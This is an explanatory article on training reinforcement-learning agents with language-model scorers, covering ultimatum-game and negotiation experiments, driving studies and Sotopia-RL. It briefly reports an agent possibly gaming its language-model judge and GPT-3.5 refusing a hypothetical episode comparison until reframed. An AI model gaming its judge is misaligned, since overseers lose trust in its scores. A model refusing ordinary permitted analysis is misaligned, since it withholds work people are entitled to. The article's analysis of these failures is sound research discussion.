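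There is good evidence that the probabilities contain useful information, at least for written answers. Wang and colleagues compared a model's most likely rating with the average of all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, partly because the most likely ratings often tie. On one benchmark, GPT-4o's most likely rating was the same for both answers in a pair 17% of the time, and the average still favored the better answer in about 72% of those ties.

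However, a graded label measures the scorer's confidence, not how well the agent did, so a p of 0.53 doesn't mean that Alice was 53% versatile. The confidence can also be systematically wrong. RoboJev's stated probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 3 percentage points on average for the familiar robot and by about 15 for the unfamiliar ones, where they were often too low.

Blair and colleagues made a more cautious use of the probabilities. Their reward was still 1 or 0, whichever label was more likely, but they also calculated

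U = 1 − |P("yes") − P("no")|

to find the episodes that the scorer was least sure about and ask the user to explain those. U is 0.28 for negotiation 1 and 0.94 for the other two.

Graded labels don't combine well with reasoning, because once the model has written out reasoning for a verdict, p is usually close to 0 or 1. One way to get both is to run the scorer several times and use the share of yes answers, which takes several times the compute. Another is to prompt the model to write a probability as a number, as Chen did with GPT-6 Astra and three other commercial models.

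### One reward at the end, or a score added to another reward

So far, the agent's only reward has been the label, given at the end of the episode. *AdaStep* (2026), a method for training language-model agents, uses the same arrangement, giving a reward of 1 at the last step for success and 0 otherwise.

The alternative is to add the scorer's score s to an existing reward R, for a total of R + λs, where λ sets how much the score counts. This suits a new hire who wants both points and versatility. If R is the points Alice won divided by 10, and s is 1 for a versatile negotiation, then λ = 0.3 makes versatility worth 3 points.

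Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, used an added score to prevent side effects, meaning damage that an agent does on the way to its goal because its reward doesn't penalize it. The agent had to fetch a key and reach a door in a 10-by-10 grid world, for a reward of 100 and a small penalty per step. A vase stood on the shortest path. GPT-3.5 rated each event the agent could cause, such as "breaking a vase", from −10 to 10, and this rating became part of the reward. During training, the agent also avoided badly rated squares with a probability that depended on the rating. For the vase, rated −3, the probability was 30%. Once trained, the agent never broke the vase, whereas an agent without the ratings broke it 215 times in 300 test episodes. With a language model, a programmer doesn't have to think of the vase in advance and write its penalty by hand.

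Wang then built a world where adding up ratings of single events gives the wrong answer. One path to the door required killing a person, rated −10, and the other required breaking ten vases, rated −3 each. The totals are −10 and −30, so the path that kills the person scores higher. To correct this, Wang had GPT-3.5 compare whole episodes. After every ten episodes, the program picked two past ones at random, listed what had happened in each ("breaking a vase x10", "killing a person x1") and asked GPT-3.5 which was better. It then slightly raised the agent's estimated value for each action in the preferred episode. By the end, the agent had gone ten test episodes without killing the person.

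The size of this effect is unclear, because Wang also writes that the agent took the vase path in almost all episodes at the start, which the ratings alone wouldn't predict. The problem also comes partly from a scale that stops at −10, and a lower limit for killing would have fixed this case. Comparing whole episodes avoids deciding how many vases a life is worth. But GPT-3.5 refused to make the comparison unless the prompt stated that the scenario was hypothetical and that one of the two outcomes would happen. A parser that skipped unusable replies would have discarded these cases, which were the ones that mattered.

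### Two driving studies

Driving already has a workable reward for speed and avoiding crashes, so researchers have added language-model scores to it. In *Human-centric Reward Optimization for Reinforcement Learning-based Automated Driving using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on a simulated highway. At each step, GPT-3.5 read a description of the traffic and chose one of five actions (change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on). The agent got 1 if it had chosen the same action and 0 otherwise, and the researchers combined this score with rewards for safety and efficiency.

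After training, the agent's choices matched the language model's about half the time. An agent trained with a prompt that put efficiency first sped up in 84% of its actions, compared with less than 1% for one trained with a prompt that put safety first. Adding the language-model term to the reward's safety and efficiency terms raised the speed score from 0.55 to 0.75 and left the collision score unchanged, though the agent also changed lanes more.

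This design rewards the agent for choosing the same action as GPT-3.5 rather than for driving well. If speeding up and changing lanes are equally good, the agent gets no reward for the one GPT-3.5 didn't choose.

Anvar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, had the model judge the agent's own action instead. Two small models that run on a single graphics card, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B, scored each step from 0 to 10. The prompt gave the car's speed and its time to collision (how soon it would hit the vehicle ahead) before and after the action. It asked for safe, smooth driving at about 30 meters per second where possible. The researchers divided the score by 10 to get s and combined it with the simulator's reward R, which also runs from 0 to 1, in three ways:

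- Dense: R + s.
- Averaged: (R + s)/2.
- Centered: R + (s − 0.5), rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Each trained agent then drove 100 test episodes without any help from the language model. With R alone, an agent trained for 50,000 steps avoided collisions in 89% of highway episodes, at an average of 26.8 meters per second. With the scores added, the results for the same amount of training were:

| Reward | Qwen3-14B: no collision | Qwen3-14B: speed (m/s) | Gemma3-12B: no collision | Gemma3-12B: speed (m/s) |
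|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 91% | 23.2 | 95% | 22.3 |
| Averaged | 57% | 27.8 | 99% | 22.6 |
| Centered | 80% | 27.0 | 97% | 22.2 |

Anvar and colleagues describe dense scoring as a pure incentive, because a score that is never negative can't reduce the reward the simulator gives an action. But a low score can still discourage an action, because the agent compares it with other actions. If the simulator gives 0.7 for speeding up and 0.6 for holding steady, and the scorer adds 0.2 and 0.8, the totals are 0.9 and 1.4, so the agent learns to hold steady.

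A score without negative values can't make a bad step worse than no step at all. When a crash ends the episode, every extra step adds a little reward, even if the scorer rates them all poorly. With the study's discount factor of 0.98, a steady score of 0.5 per step adds up to as much as 25 over a long drive. This makes staying on the road very valuable, which favors slow driving.

The rescaling cancels the centering, which should have helped with this by turning a score of 0.2 into −0.3. R + s − 0.5 runs from −0.5 to 1.5. Adding 0.5 and halving the result brings it back to between 0 and 1 and gives (R + s)/2, which is the averaged reward. The dense reward is twice as large, and doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. By the published formulas, centering changed nothing, so the gap between 57% and 80% for Qwen3-14B must have another cause. It could be chance, since each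 figure seems to come from a single training run, or the code may differ from the formulas. In either case, we can't tell from the study whether centering helps.

The difference between the two scorers is more consistent. Gemma3-12B's scores produced slow, safe drivers under all three formulas, despite the request for 30 meters per second. The simulator may have exaggerated the safety benefit of driving slowly, because faster cars pull away from a slow one and leave it with less traffic to hit. The transcript also gave the scorer too little information to judge lane changes. The agent received the time to collision for the neighboring lanes, but the prompt included it only for the current lane.

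### What the scoring costs

With one label per episode, a training run of 10,000 episodes takes 10,000 calls to the scorer. By Su and colleagues' estimates for GPT-4, those calls would cost $100 to $1,000 and take 3 to 28 hours if run one after another. Chen estimates that RoboJev, a smaller model, costs about $0.19 per 1,000 labels on a rented processor, or about $2 for the whole run, not counting the work of preparing the video.

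Batching mainly saves time. The agent plays, say, 100 episodes with the same policy, the scorer labels them all in parallel, and the learning algorithm then updates the policy once. At one to ten seconds per call, the 10,000 labels would take about 2 to 17 minutes of waiting. But the agent learns from each label a little later.

Caching saves calls by storing each transcript with its label and reusing the label if the same transcript comes back. This works best when few different episodes are possible. In their two simplest tasks, Kwon and colleagues collected the scorer's answers before training and reused them throughout. In the ultimatum game, they saved its responses to 50 proposals and used them to train agents for 10,000 steps. In the matrix games, one answer per game and objective covered all four outcomes. Only the negotiation agents needed fresh labels as they learned, because there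 are too many possible negotiations to list beforehand.

The scorer can also judge several episodes in one call. OpenPipe's *RULER* gives it a group of episodes of the same task (OpenPipe recommends four to eight) and has it score them relative to one another. OpenPipe reports that agents trained this way slightly outperformed agents trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks.

For long runs, training a smaller copy of the scorer can save money. A large model labels a few thousand episodes, and a small model learns to predict those labels and then supplies the reward. Chen did this for part of RoboJev's training data. About 10,000 of its 52,598 episodes had labels from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Chen kept only those on which both models agreed with at least 90% confidence. In the negotiation game, the small network needed hundreds of labelled examples. The scorer could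 supply them for a few dollars, and the user would still write only three.

The copy also learns the large model's mistakes, so the two models can agree and both be wrong. The copy may become less reliable as the agent improves, because the agent starts to behave in ways that were missing from the copy's training data. A programmer can check for this by sending a small share of new episodes to the large model throughout training, and can retrain the copy when the two models begin to disagree.

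## The ultimatum game, worked through

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum of money to a responder. If the responder accepts, each keeps the agreed share, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. The game has only one offer and one reply, so it is the easiest of Kwon and colleagues' experiments to follow from the prompt to the trained agent.

A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, since $1 is better than nothing. A proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible, but people don't play that way. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, trace the game to a 1982 experiment and note that responders often reject offers they consider unfair, even though it costs them money. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*,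 put the usual cutoff for accepting an offer at about 30% of the total.

People don't seem to mind when software rejects an offer. Niszczota and Antoniou asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US, across two experiments, how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants judged it no less appropriate for a language model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for a person to reject the same offer. So a user could reasonably want an agent that turns money down.

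### Where a cutoff of 30% comes from

A standard explanation is inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. Suppose the responder's share of the money is x, and x is less than half. In the best-known model, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, the offer is worth

U = x − α(1 − 2x)

to the responder. Here 1 − 2x is how far the responder falls behind the proposer, and α is how much the responder dislikes that. Rejecting is worth 0, so the responder accepts when U is positive, which works out as

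x > α / (1 + 2α).

*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni, 2025) gives 0.6 to 1.0 as the typical range of α in experiments with people. That puts the cutoff between 27% and 33%, close to the observed 30%.

The cutoff never passes 50%, however large α gets. A responder who turns down 55% of the money must dislike being ahead, which lowers utility by β(2x − 1) in this model. Rejecting 55% requires a β above 5.5, while typical human values are 0.2 to 0.3. Yet two of the experiment's five objectives call for rejecting offers of more than half.

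### Five rules and fifty offers

Kwon and colleagues trained an agent to play the responder. They wrote five constructed objectives:

- Reject anything below 30% of the total. Their example is a student.
- Reject anything below 60%. Their example is a wealthier person.
- Reject unfair offers below $10, and accept other unfair offers.
- Do the same with a limit of $100.
- Reject anything but an exactly even split.

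They don't define "unfair". If it means less than half, the correct decisions for four sample offers are as follows:

| Offer | 30% rule | 60% rule | $10 rule | $100 rule | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 of $10 | accept | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| $8 of $20 | accept | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| $40 of $200 | reject | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| $140 of $200 | accept | accept | accept | accept | reject |

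The prompt illustrated the rule with either ten examples without explanations or one example with a short explanation, but never stated it. Each example gave a proposed split, the responder's decision, and a yes or no label for whether that decision was right. Under the 30% rule, rejecting an offer of 20% would be labelled yes. The researchers generated the ten splits at random and used the same ones for the 30% and 60% rules, so only the labels differed.

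The rewards came from the scorer's saved answers about 50 other random offers. If the offers came up equally often, the agent met each one about 200 times over the 10,000 training steps. DQN, its learning algorithm, estimates the reward for accepting and for rejecting each offer. The game ends after one reply, so there are no later rewards to consider, and the trained agent takes the action with the higher estimate.

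### What the scorer and the baseline learned

With ten examples, the scorer and the supervised baseline were about equally accurate. A cutoff is easy to learn from ten labels, even without any knowledge of people or fairness. If the offers are spread at random between 0 and 100%, the nearest offers on either side of a 30% cutoff are about 18 points apart on average. A learner that puts its cutoff halfway between them misses the true cutoff by 4 or 5 points on average, so about 95% of its labels are correct.

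With one explained example, the scorer stayed accurate and the baseline got much worse. A single label can't distinguish the rules, because a user who approves of rejecting a 20% offer could have a cutoff of 30% or 60%. The scorer could also use the explanation, but the baseline took only numbers as input. Removing the explanation lowered the scorer's label accuracy by the 32 points mentioned earlier, and Kwon and colleagues found that agent accuracy also fell by 28.8 points.

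Averaged over the objectives, label accuracy was 0.91 for the scorer and 0.67 for the baseline. Agents trained on those labels had accuracies of 0.90 and 0.67, and agents trained on the true rules reached 1.00. Agent accuracy follows label accuracy more closely here than in the matrix games because each offer has exactly one right reply.

The baseline's 0.67 is a poor score because agents that ignored the offer would do about as well. If offers were evenly spread, always accepting would be right 70% of the time under the 30% rule, and always rejecting would be right 60% of the time under the 60% rule.

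The researchers kept whichever version of the baseline did best on the 50 test offers, which favors the baseline, so its low score isn't the result of an unlucky training run. But the one-example test compares a label plus a sentence with a label alone, so it shows that the sentence is valuable and that a language model can use it, not that a language model learns more from the same data.

The even-split objective is a weak test. Both the scorer and the baseline got perfect scores on it, which Kwon and colleagues call trivial. A randomly generated offer is rarely exactly 50%, so an agent that rejected everything, including the even split its user wants, would be right almost every time. If the averages above include this objective, the other four averaged about 0.89 for the scorer's labels and 0.59 for the baseline's.

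### When the scorer infers 40% instead of 30%

Suppose a user's cutoff is 30%, but the scorer infers from the prompt that it is 40%. The labels, and what the agent learns from them, are then:

| Offer | What the user wants | Label for accepting | Label for rejecting | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | reject | 0 | 1 | reject |
| 35% | accept | 0 (wrong) | 1 (wrong) | reject |
| 70% | accept | 1 | 0 | accept |

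If offers are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, a tenth of them fall between 30% and 40%, so a tenth of the labels are wrong. For an offer of 35%, the agent gets 0 every time it accepts and 1 every time it rejects. Its estimates settle on those values, and it learns the scorer's 40% rule exactly. It then matches all of the scorer's labels but follows the user's rule on 90% of offers, and training it for longer won't raise that figure.

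The result would be different if each label had an independent 10% chance of being wrong every time it was generated. Accepting a 35% offer would then earn 0.9 on average and rejecting it 0.1, so the agent would learn the user's rule. Saving the labels for reuse, as Kwon and colleagues did, removes some of this protection, because an offer that is mislabeled once stays mislabeled every time it comes up.

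With $100 to divide and evenly spread offers, a responder with a 30% cutoff earns $45.50 per game on average, and one with a 40% cutoff earns $42, so the mistake costs the user $3.50 per game. But real offers may not be evenly spread. If proposers know that people tend to refuse less than 30%, many of them may offer slightly more. If half of all offers fell between 30% and 40%, the same agent would be wrong half the time, even though the scorer's error hadn't changed. So 90% accuracy on evenly spread offers doesn't guarantee 90% accuracy in use.

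### What one-line rules can show

A programmer could write any of the five objectives in a line of code, such as "accept if the offer is at least 30% of the total", and the code would never mislabel an offer. But Kwon and colleagues argue that a user may not know the exact percentage, say 32.4%, and may find it easier to mark a few splits as good or bad.

That's plausible, but it's a weak argument for using a language model. A program could ask the user about an offer of 50%, then 25% or 75% depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. Seven questions would locate the cutoff to within one percentage point.

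The ultimatum experiment shows that the whole procedure works on a small problem. A language model can turn one explained example into labels consistent enough to train an agent. The experiment doesn't test whether a model can do this for an objective that nobody can write as a formula, because all of its objectives can be written that way.

Real responders may well have an objective that depends on more than the percentage offered. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment in which people raised their minimum acceptable offer when a language model had made the offer. Someone might also accept 20% from a friend who is short of money and refuse 40% from a colleague who had promised half. A scorer could take the friend's situation and the colleague's promise into account if they appeared in the transcript, while the one-line rule uses only the percentage. Kwon and colleagues' test included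 no such background with the offers, so it could not show this advantage.

### Copying a responder instead of rewarding one

A language model can also supply demonstrations, which are examples of a responder's behavior for the agent to imitate. Coletta and colleagues told GPT-4 to impersonate either "a human called Jerry" or a Jerry who cares a lot about fairness. They asked it ten times how Jerry would reply to each whole-dollar offer out of $10. They then trained a network to reproduce the proportions of acceptances and rejections, while a second program learned to make offers that maximized its own earnings.

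When the responder learned only from the money it earned, it accepted every offer, and the proposer learned to make unfair ones. With the imitated human, they settled on $2 for the responder and $8 for the proposer. With the imitated fair-minded Jerry, they settled on roughly equal shares. Coletta and colleagues consider the $2 result consistent with human studies, but the match is only approximate, since those studies found that people become less likely to accept offers below $3.

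Imitation preserves inconsistency in the demonstrations, which training on a reward tends to remove. If GPT-4 rejects $2 in six answers out of ten, an imitator learns to reject it about 60% of the time, while an agent rewarded for the more common answer would learn to reject it every time. Imitation is therefore better suited to simulating people, and Coletta and colleagues point out that it can also capture behavior that comes from mistaken beliefs instead of from a goal. Someone who wants an agent to act on their behalf probably prefers one that behaves consistently. Imitation also needs demonstrations that cover every situation the agent might face, which is easy with eleven possible offers and much harder in a long negotiation.

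The experiment with a learning proposer also shows why refusing an offer can earn the responder more money later. Kwon and colleagues drew their offers at random, so rejecting one could not improve later offers. A proposer that adapts will learn to offer just enough for the responder to accept. Against that proposer, the agent that had mistakenly learned a 40% cutoff would probably earn more than one with the 30% cutoff its user wanted.

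### Language models in the responder's seat

Most research on language models and the ultimatum game involves no training and has the model play the responder. The model then isn't applying anyone's stated objective, so the results don't show how accurately it would score an agent's behavior. But they suggest where a model might put the cutoff for rejecting offers when a scoring prompt doesn't specify one, as when the prompt gives only a single unexplained example.

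Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, gave OpenAI models a description of the game with two named players and had them complete a sentence about what the responder decided. The largest model they tested on this game closely matched human acceptance rates, almost always accepting offers of half or more and rarely accepting offers of 10% or less. That model was apparently text-davinci-002, which Kwon and colleagues used as their scorer. Smaller models accepted at the same rate whatever the offer.

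The players' names also affected acceptance rates. Simulated men accepted $2 out of $10 from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. If the same tendency affects scoring, the label could depend on the players' names, so it would be sensible to remove them from the transcript unless the user's objective refers to them.

Later models differ widely. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports that in past studies language models rejected low offers unless the prompt told them to maximize their payoff, though results varied by model and prompt. Corazzini and colleagues found that Gemma-7B, a small Google model, accepted practically any positive offer even without being told to maximize anything. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B reject unfair offers more often by steering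 it toward sadness or disgust, which also make people reject such offers more often.

The most direct lesson for prompt writers comes from Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*. By default, Llama-3.3-70B began accepting at about 30 tokens out of 100. When they told it to be altruistic, it began accepting at 10. They also put six worked examples with reasoning in the prompt, and changing only how many ended in acceptance moved the cutoff between roughly 10 and 40. A scorer might be less easily swayed, since it judges a decision instead of making one. Still, a 30-point swing is three times the error in the 40% example above, which is one more reason to include examples close to the cutoff.

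Nobody seems to have repeated the reward experiment with a current model as the scorer, or with cutoffs taken from real users. Changing only the model would add little, because a current model could easily work out whether $40 is at least 30% of $200. Cutoffs from real users would be a harder test. In *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce people's choices in ten game roles, including the ultimatum responder, by giving GPT-4.1 short profiles such as "Fairness: 4 out of 5". Without a profile, the model's choices bunched at one or two values, while people's varied widely. Profiles helped a great deal, but for 448 of the 1,734 people who had played at least five roles, no profile came within 10% of their choices on average.

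A repeat with real users would also need more test offers near each person's cutoff. If 50 offers are spread evenly, only about five fall within 5 points of the cutoff, and those are the ones that would show whether the scorer had found it.

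## Negotiation agents trained toward a chosen style

A negotiation is much longer than one offer and one reply. To test whether the scorer could still label such episodes correctly, Kwon and colleagues returned to the game in which Alice and Bob divide books, hats and balls.

### Four styles

Each pool contains one to four of each item, the talks can last up to 100 steps, and both players still get zero if they fail to reach a deal. The agents choose from five dialogue acts (propose, insist, agree, disagree and end) instead of writing English sentences. Using fixed acts makes their strategies easier to interpret and avoids the degenerate dialogue that can result when agents also have to compose sentences.

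Kwon and colleagues trained Alice in four styles, each with an exact rule as its constructed objective:

- Versatile: Alice never makes the same proposal twice.
- Push-over: Alice gets fewer points than Bob.
- Competitive: Alice gets more points than Bob.
- Stubborn: Alice repeatedly makes the same proposal.

For each style, the scorer's prompt contained only three explained examples, not these rules. The examples came from an agent trained only to win points, and the researchers made sure that the three didn't all have the same label.

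The negotiation described earlier, in which Alice ended up with the book and two balls, came from the agent trained to be versatile. Kwon and colleagues also show what the other three agents did with the same items (a hat worth 7 to each player, three balls worth 1 each to Alice alone, and a book worth 3 to Bob alone). The competitive agent's talks went like this:

1. Alice proposes to take the book and all three balls. That is worth 3 points to her and leaves Bob the hat, for 7.
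2. Bob proposes to take the book and the hat, which would give him 10 and Alice 3.
3. Alice insists on the hat and all three balls, which would give her 10 and Bob 3.
4. Bob agrees.

Alice was competitive, since she beat Bob by 7 points, and so she wasn't a push-over. She was also versatile, because her two demands differed, and for the same reason she wasn't stubborn. Applying the rules to all four samples gives these labels:

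| Agent trained to be | What Alice asked for | Points (Alice, Bob) | Versatile | Push-over | Competitive | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | book and hat; then book and two balls | 2, 7 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Push-over | book and three balls | 3, 10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Competitive | book and three balls; then hat and three balls | 10, 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Stubborn | hat and one ball, five times; then the hat alone | 0, 0 | no | no | no | yes |

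Three of the four negotiations count as versatile, including one in which Alice made a single offer and then accepted Bob's. In the stubborn agent's negotiation, Bob asked for the hat every time. Alice eventually gave up the ball but still wanted the hat, so Bob refused and both got nothing, which is neither a competitive result nor a push-over's.

### What the trained agents did

Alice started as a network trained to imitate human negotiators. Kwon and colleagues then trained it with REINFORCE in one pass through 250 sets of items and values, using the scorer's labels as the reward. That suggests only a few hundred labels per agent. Bob, also trained by supervised learning, stayed the same.

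The scorer's labels were more accurate than the supervised baseline's (90% against 50%, averaged over the four styles), and they also produced better agents. Agents trained on the scorer's labels negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, compared with 33% for those trained on the baseline's labels. Agents trained on the exact rules reached only 84%. Even perfect labels don't guarantee success, because Alice can't see Bob's values and Bob can refuse a deal.

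The results varied a lot between styles and training runs, so the gap between 80% and 84% is too small to mean much. For the competitive style, the exact rule could even be a worse training signal. Agents trained on it ended more talks in disagreement, which gives both sides 0 and fails the rule.

Kwon and colleagues tested whether agents trained with the scorer differed in style by measuring how many more points Alice won than Bob, the share of her moves that were unique within a negotiation (diversity), and how often the talks ended in a deal.

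| Style | Point advantage | Diversity | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Push-over | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
| Stubborn | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

On average, the versatile agent scored about the same as Bob, even though its objective would have allowed it to give everything away. The push-over agent closed every deal but gave up about 3 points in doing so.

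The stubborn agent repeated itself about half the time and lost almost a fifth of its deals, yet it still did better than Bob on average, though results varied widely between runs. That advantage might not hold against people. Bob never learned to punish repetition, and the points-driven agents of Lewis and colleagues lost many deals when they kept repeating the same demand to humans.

### How a baseline can match the scorer and still fail

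On the versatile style, the baseline's labels were about as accurate as the scorer's, but the agent trained on them performed much worse. The baseline had learned to give a negative label 96% of the time, which was usually correct because about 70% of Alice's negotiations during training broke the style's rule.

Among 100 of those negotiations, 30 are versatile and 70 are not, but the baseline labels only four as versatile. Its accuracy is 74% if all four labels are right and 66% if all four are wrong. Either way, at least 26 of the 30 versatile negotiations earn the same reward as a failure. When nearly every reward is zero, few episodes differ much from the average reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

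Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem, since the baseline's was between 47% and 57%, about what guessing would achieve.

If the scorer's accuracy on "versatile" was also close to 70%, it must have averaged about 97% on the other three styles to reach 90% overall. So it was probably much less accurate on "versatile" than the overall figure suggests. It must still have given enough correct yes labels to train that style, since Alice ended up almost never repeating herself.

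### More labels or a smaller model

The baseline had an easier input than the scorer because it received the items, moves and outcome as structured data instead of text. It fit its three training examples perfectly in every style, which shows how little three examples constrain a network with no prior training on what "stubborn" means. Even when Kwon and colleagues added examples with equal numbers of yes and no, the baseline needed hundreds more to match the scorer. Ten had been enough in the ultimatum game, but there the baseline only had to learn a single cutoff, whereas a repeated proposal can occur anywhere in a conversation.

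The scorer's size also mattered. Kwon and colleagues replaced their scorer, which had about 175 billion parameters, with GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion. Label accuracy fell by 15 points, to about 75%, which was still 24 points above the baseline. Agent accuracy fell by 49 points, to about 31%, slightly below the baseline, so GPT-2's more accurate labels did not produce a better agent.

GPT-2 dates from 2019, so its failure is weak evidence about the small models available now. Nobody seems to have repeated the four-style experiment with a newer scorer. A current model should easily find a repeated proposal in a short list of moves, so a more informative test would let the agents speak.

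### Scoring agents that speak in sentences

Much of the later work on conversational agents uses Sotopia, a simulated environment in which two characters played by language models talk while each pursues a private goal. The scenarios include negotiation, persuasion and collaboration. After the conversation, another language model scores each character on seven dimensions. *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding* (2026) describes these dimensions, which include how far the character achieved its goal (0 to 10), how the conversation affected the relationship (−5 to 5), what the character learned (0 to 10) and whether it kept its secrets (−10 to 0).

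One way to train such an agent is to judge the whole conversation at the end, as Kwon and colleagues did. In *One Model, All Roles* (2026), GPT-5 scores every participant on all seven dimensions after up to five turns each. But a free-text conversation involves many more choices than one limited to a few fixed moves, and a single score at the end doesn't show which choices helped.

Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, had GPT-4o divide the score among the agent's utterances. GPT-4o reads the finished conversation and gives utterance t an attribution A_t between 0 and 1 for its contribution. If G is the score of the whole conversation on one dimension, the utterance earns

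r_t = G × A_t

on that dimension. The attributions don't have to add up to 1, so several utterances can each get full credit. Yu and colleagues did this for goal, relationship and knowledge, rescaled each result to run from 0 to 1, and took the average:

reward = (r̃_goal + r̃_relationship + r̃_knowledge) / 3, where r̃ = (r − min) / (max − min).

Suppose Alice talks Bob into giving her the hat, and GPT-4o scores her 8 for the goal, 2 for the relationship and 6 for knowledge. Suppose also that the lowest and highest values of r in the training data are the ends of each scale. Three of her utterances might then earn:

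| Utterance | Goal | Relationship | Knowledge | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks why Bob wants the hat | 8 × 0.5 = 4, rescaled to 0.4 | 2 × 0.5 = 1, rescaled to 0.6 | 6 × 1 = 6, rescaled to 0.6 | 0.53 |
| Offers the book in exchange | 8 × 1 = 8, rescaled to 0.8 | 2 × 1 = 2, rescaled to 0.7 | 6 × 0 = 0, rescaled to 0 | 0.50 |
| Repeats her demand | 8 × 0 = 0, rescaled to 0 | 2 × 0 = 0, rescaled to 0.5 | 6 × 0 = 0, rescaled to 0 | 0.17 |

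If only the goal counted, the offer would score twice as high as the question. When all three dimensions count, the question scores slightly higher, so the agent has a reason to find out what Bob wants.

The published rescaling formula seems to take the minimum and maximum over the utterances of a single conversation. If so, G cancels out because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and a failed negotiation is rewarded as much as a successful one. Taking the minimum and maximum over the whole dataset, as in the example, avoids this.

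GPT-4o assigned rewards only to recorded conversations. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to predict those rewards from the conversation up to each utterance, and its predictions served as the reward while the agent trained.

### Results of Sotopia-RL

The agent was also a Qwen2.5-7B model, first trained to imitate conversations between copies of GPT-4o. On Sotopia's 14 hardest scenarios, the agent with only this imitation training scored 6.76 out of 10 for achieving its goal when its partner was trained the same way. Yu and colleagues' full method raised the agent's score to 7.81 with the same partner. When the partner was GPT-4o, the fully trained agent scored 7.17 and GPT-4o in the agent's role scored 6.97. Over all 90 scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.42, the agent 8.31 and GPT-4o 8.19.

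The agent's score depended heavily on how GPT-4o assigned credit. When every utterance received the full score of its conversation, the agent scored 5.61, worse than the imitator. It scored 7.21 when GPT-4o attributed the goal score utterance by utterance. GPT-4o also needed to know how the conversation ended, because a question that seems idle when Alice asks it may turn out to be what got her the hat. With labels based only on what had come before each utterance, the agent scored 6.69, no better than imitation.

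The choice of dimensions had some odd effects. Rewarding only the relationship raised the goal score to 7.24, about as much as rewarding the goal itself. Adding believability to the other three dimensions lowered the goal score from 7.81 to 6.30. Yu and colleagues suggest that believability has little to do with achieving a goal and diverted the reward model from it.

GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged these results, so an agent could score well by learning to produce what GPT-4o scores highly. Yu and colleagues checked for this by using four other language models as judges, and the improvement remained. It was smaller with human raters, who scored the full method 0.48 points above Sotopia-π, an earlier training method, compared with 0.97 points when GPT-4o judged. Using three dimensions instead of the goal alone raised the score by 0.60 points with GPT-4o as judge, but by only 0.09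 with human raters.

The agent also became worse at keeping secrets, which the reward left out. Its average secrecy score across all the scenarios fell from −0.09 to −0.61, a small drop on a scale that goes down to −10. With other weightings of the same three dimensions, the score fell as low as −1.31. Rewarding an agent for exchanging information and building rapport may well encourage it to say too much. A user whose agent knows their lowest acceptable salary would want secrecy in the reward, or a program that ends the talks if the agent reveals the figure.

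A successor, *SocialRL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), breaks the judgment into more parts. It scores every turn on six dimensions, including progress toward the goal and attention to the relationship. For each dimension, a model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria suited to that point in the conversation and checks whether the turn meets them. The weights favor rapport early on, the goal in the middle, and closing on good terms at the end. *SocialRL* also scores the final outcome. A conversation with ten agent turns requires 120 to 240 yes-or-no judgments, where Kwon and colleagues needed one.

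On 259 test scenarios, averaged over four opponents, a Qwen2.5-7B agent trained this way achieved its goal 52.3% of the time, compared with 48.6% for one trained with Sotopia-RL. Its relationship score was also higher (35.8 against 26.0, both multiplied by 100). GPT-5.5, without this training, reached 69.0% and 38.8. Language models again judged these results. The model also makes up the criteria during the conversation, so the user has less control over what counts as good behavior than with a list written in advance.

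### Rewards computed from the deal

Other researchers have gone in the opposite direction and kept judges out of the reward altogether. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to haggle over products from Amazon. Each of its messages contains private reasoning, a sentence or two for the seller, and a tagged move such as an offer of $35. A program can read the tag, so nobody has to interpret the sentences. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward is

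R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, paying $35 earns the buyer a reward of 15/20, or 0.75. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget ends the talks with a reward of −1. The buyer's best option is therefore to walk away when the seller's cost is above the budget.

Liu and colleagues avoid judges because approval and profit can conflict. They found that untrained models often gave in within a few turns, revealed their limits, or went over budget to get a deal. In a second study, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that human raters tend to reward agreeableness, so models trained on their preferences become too accommodating.

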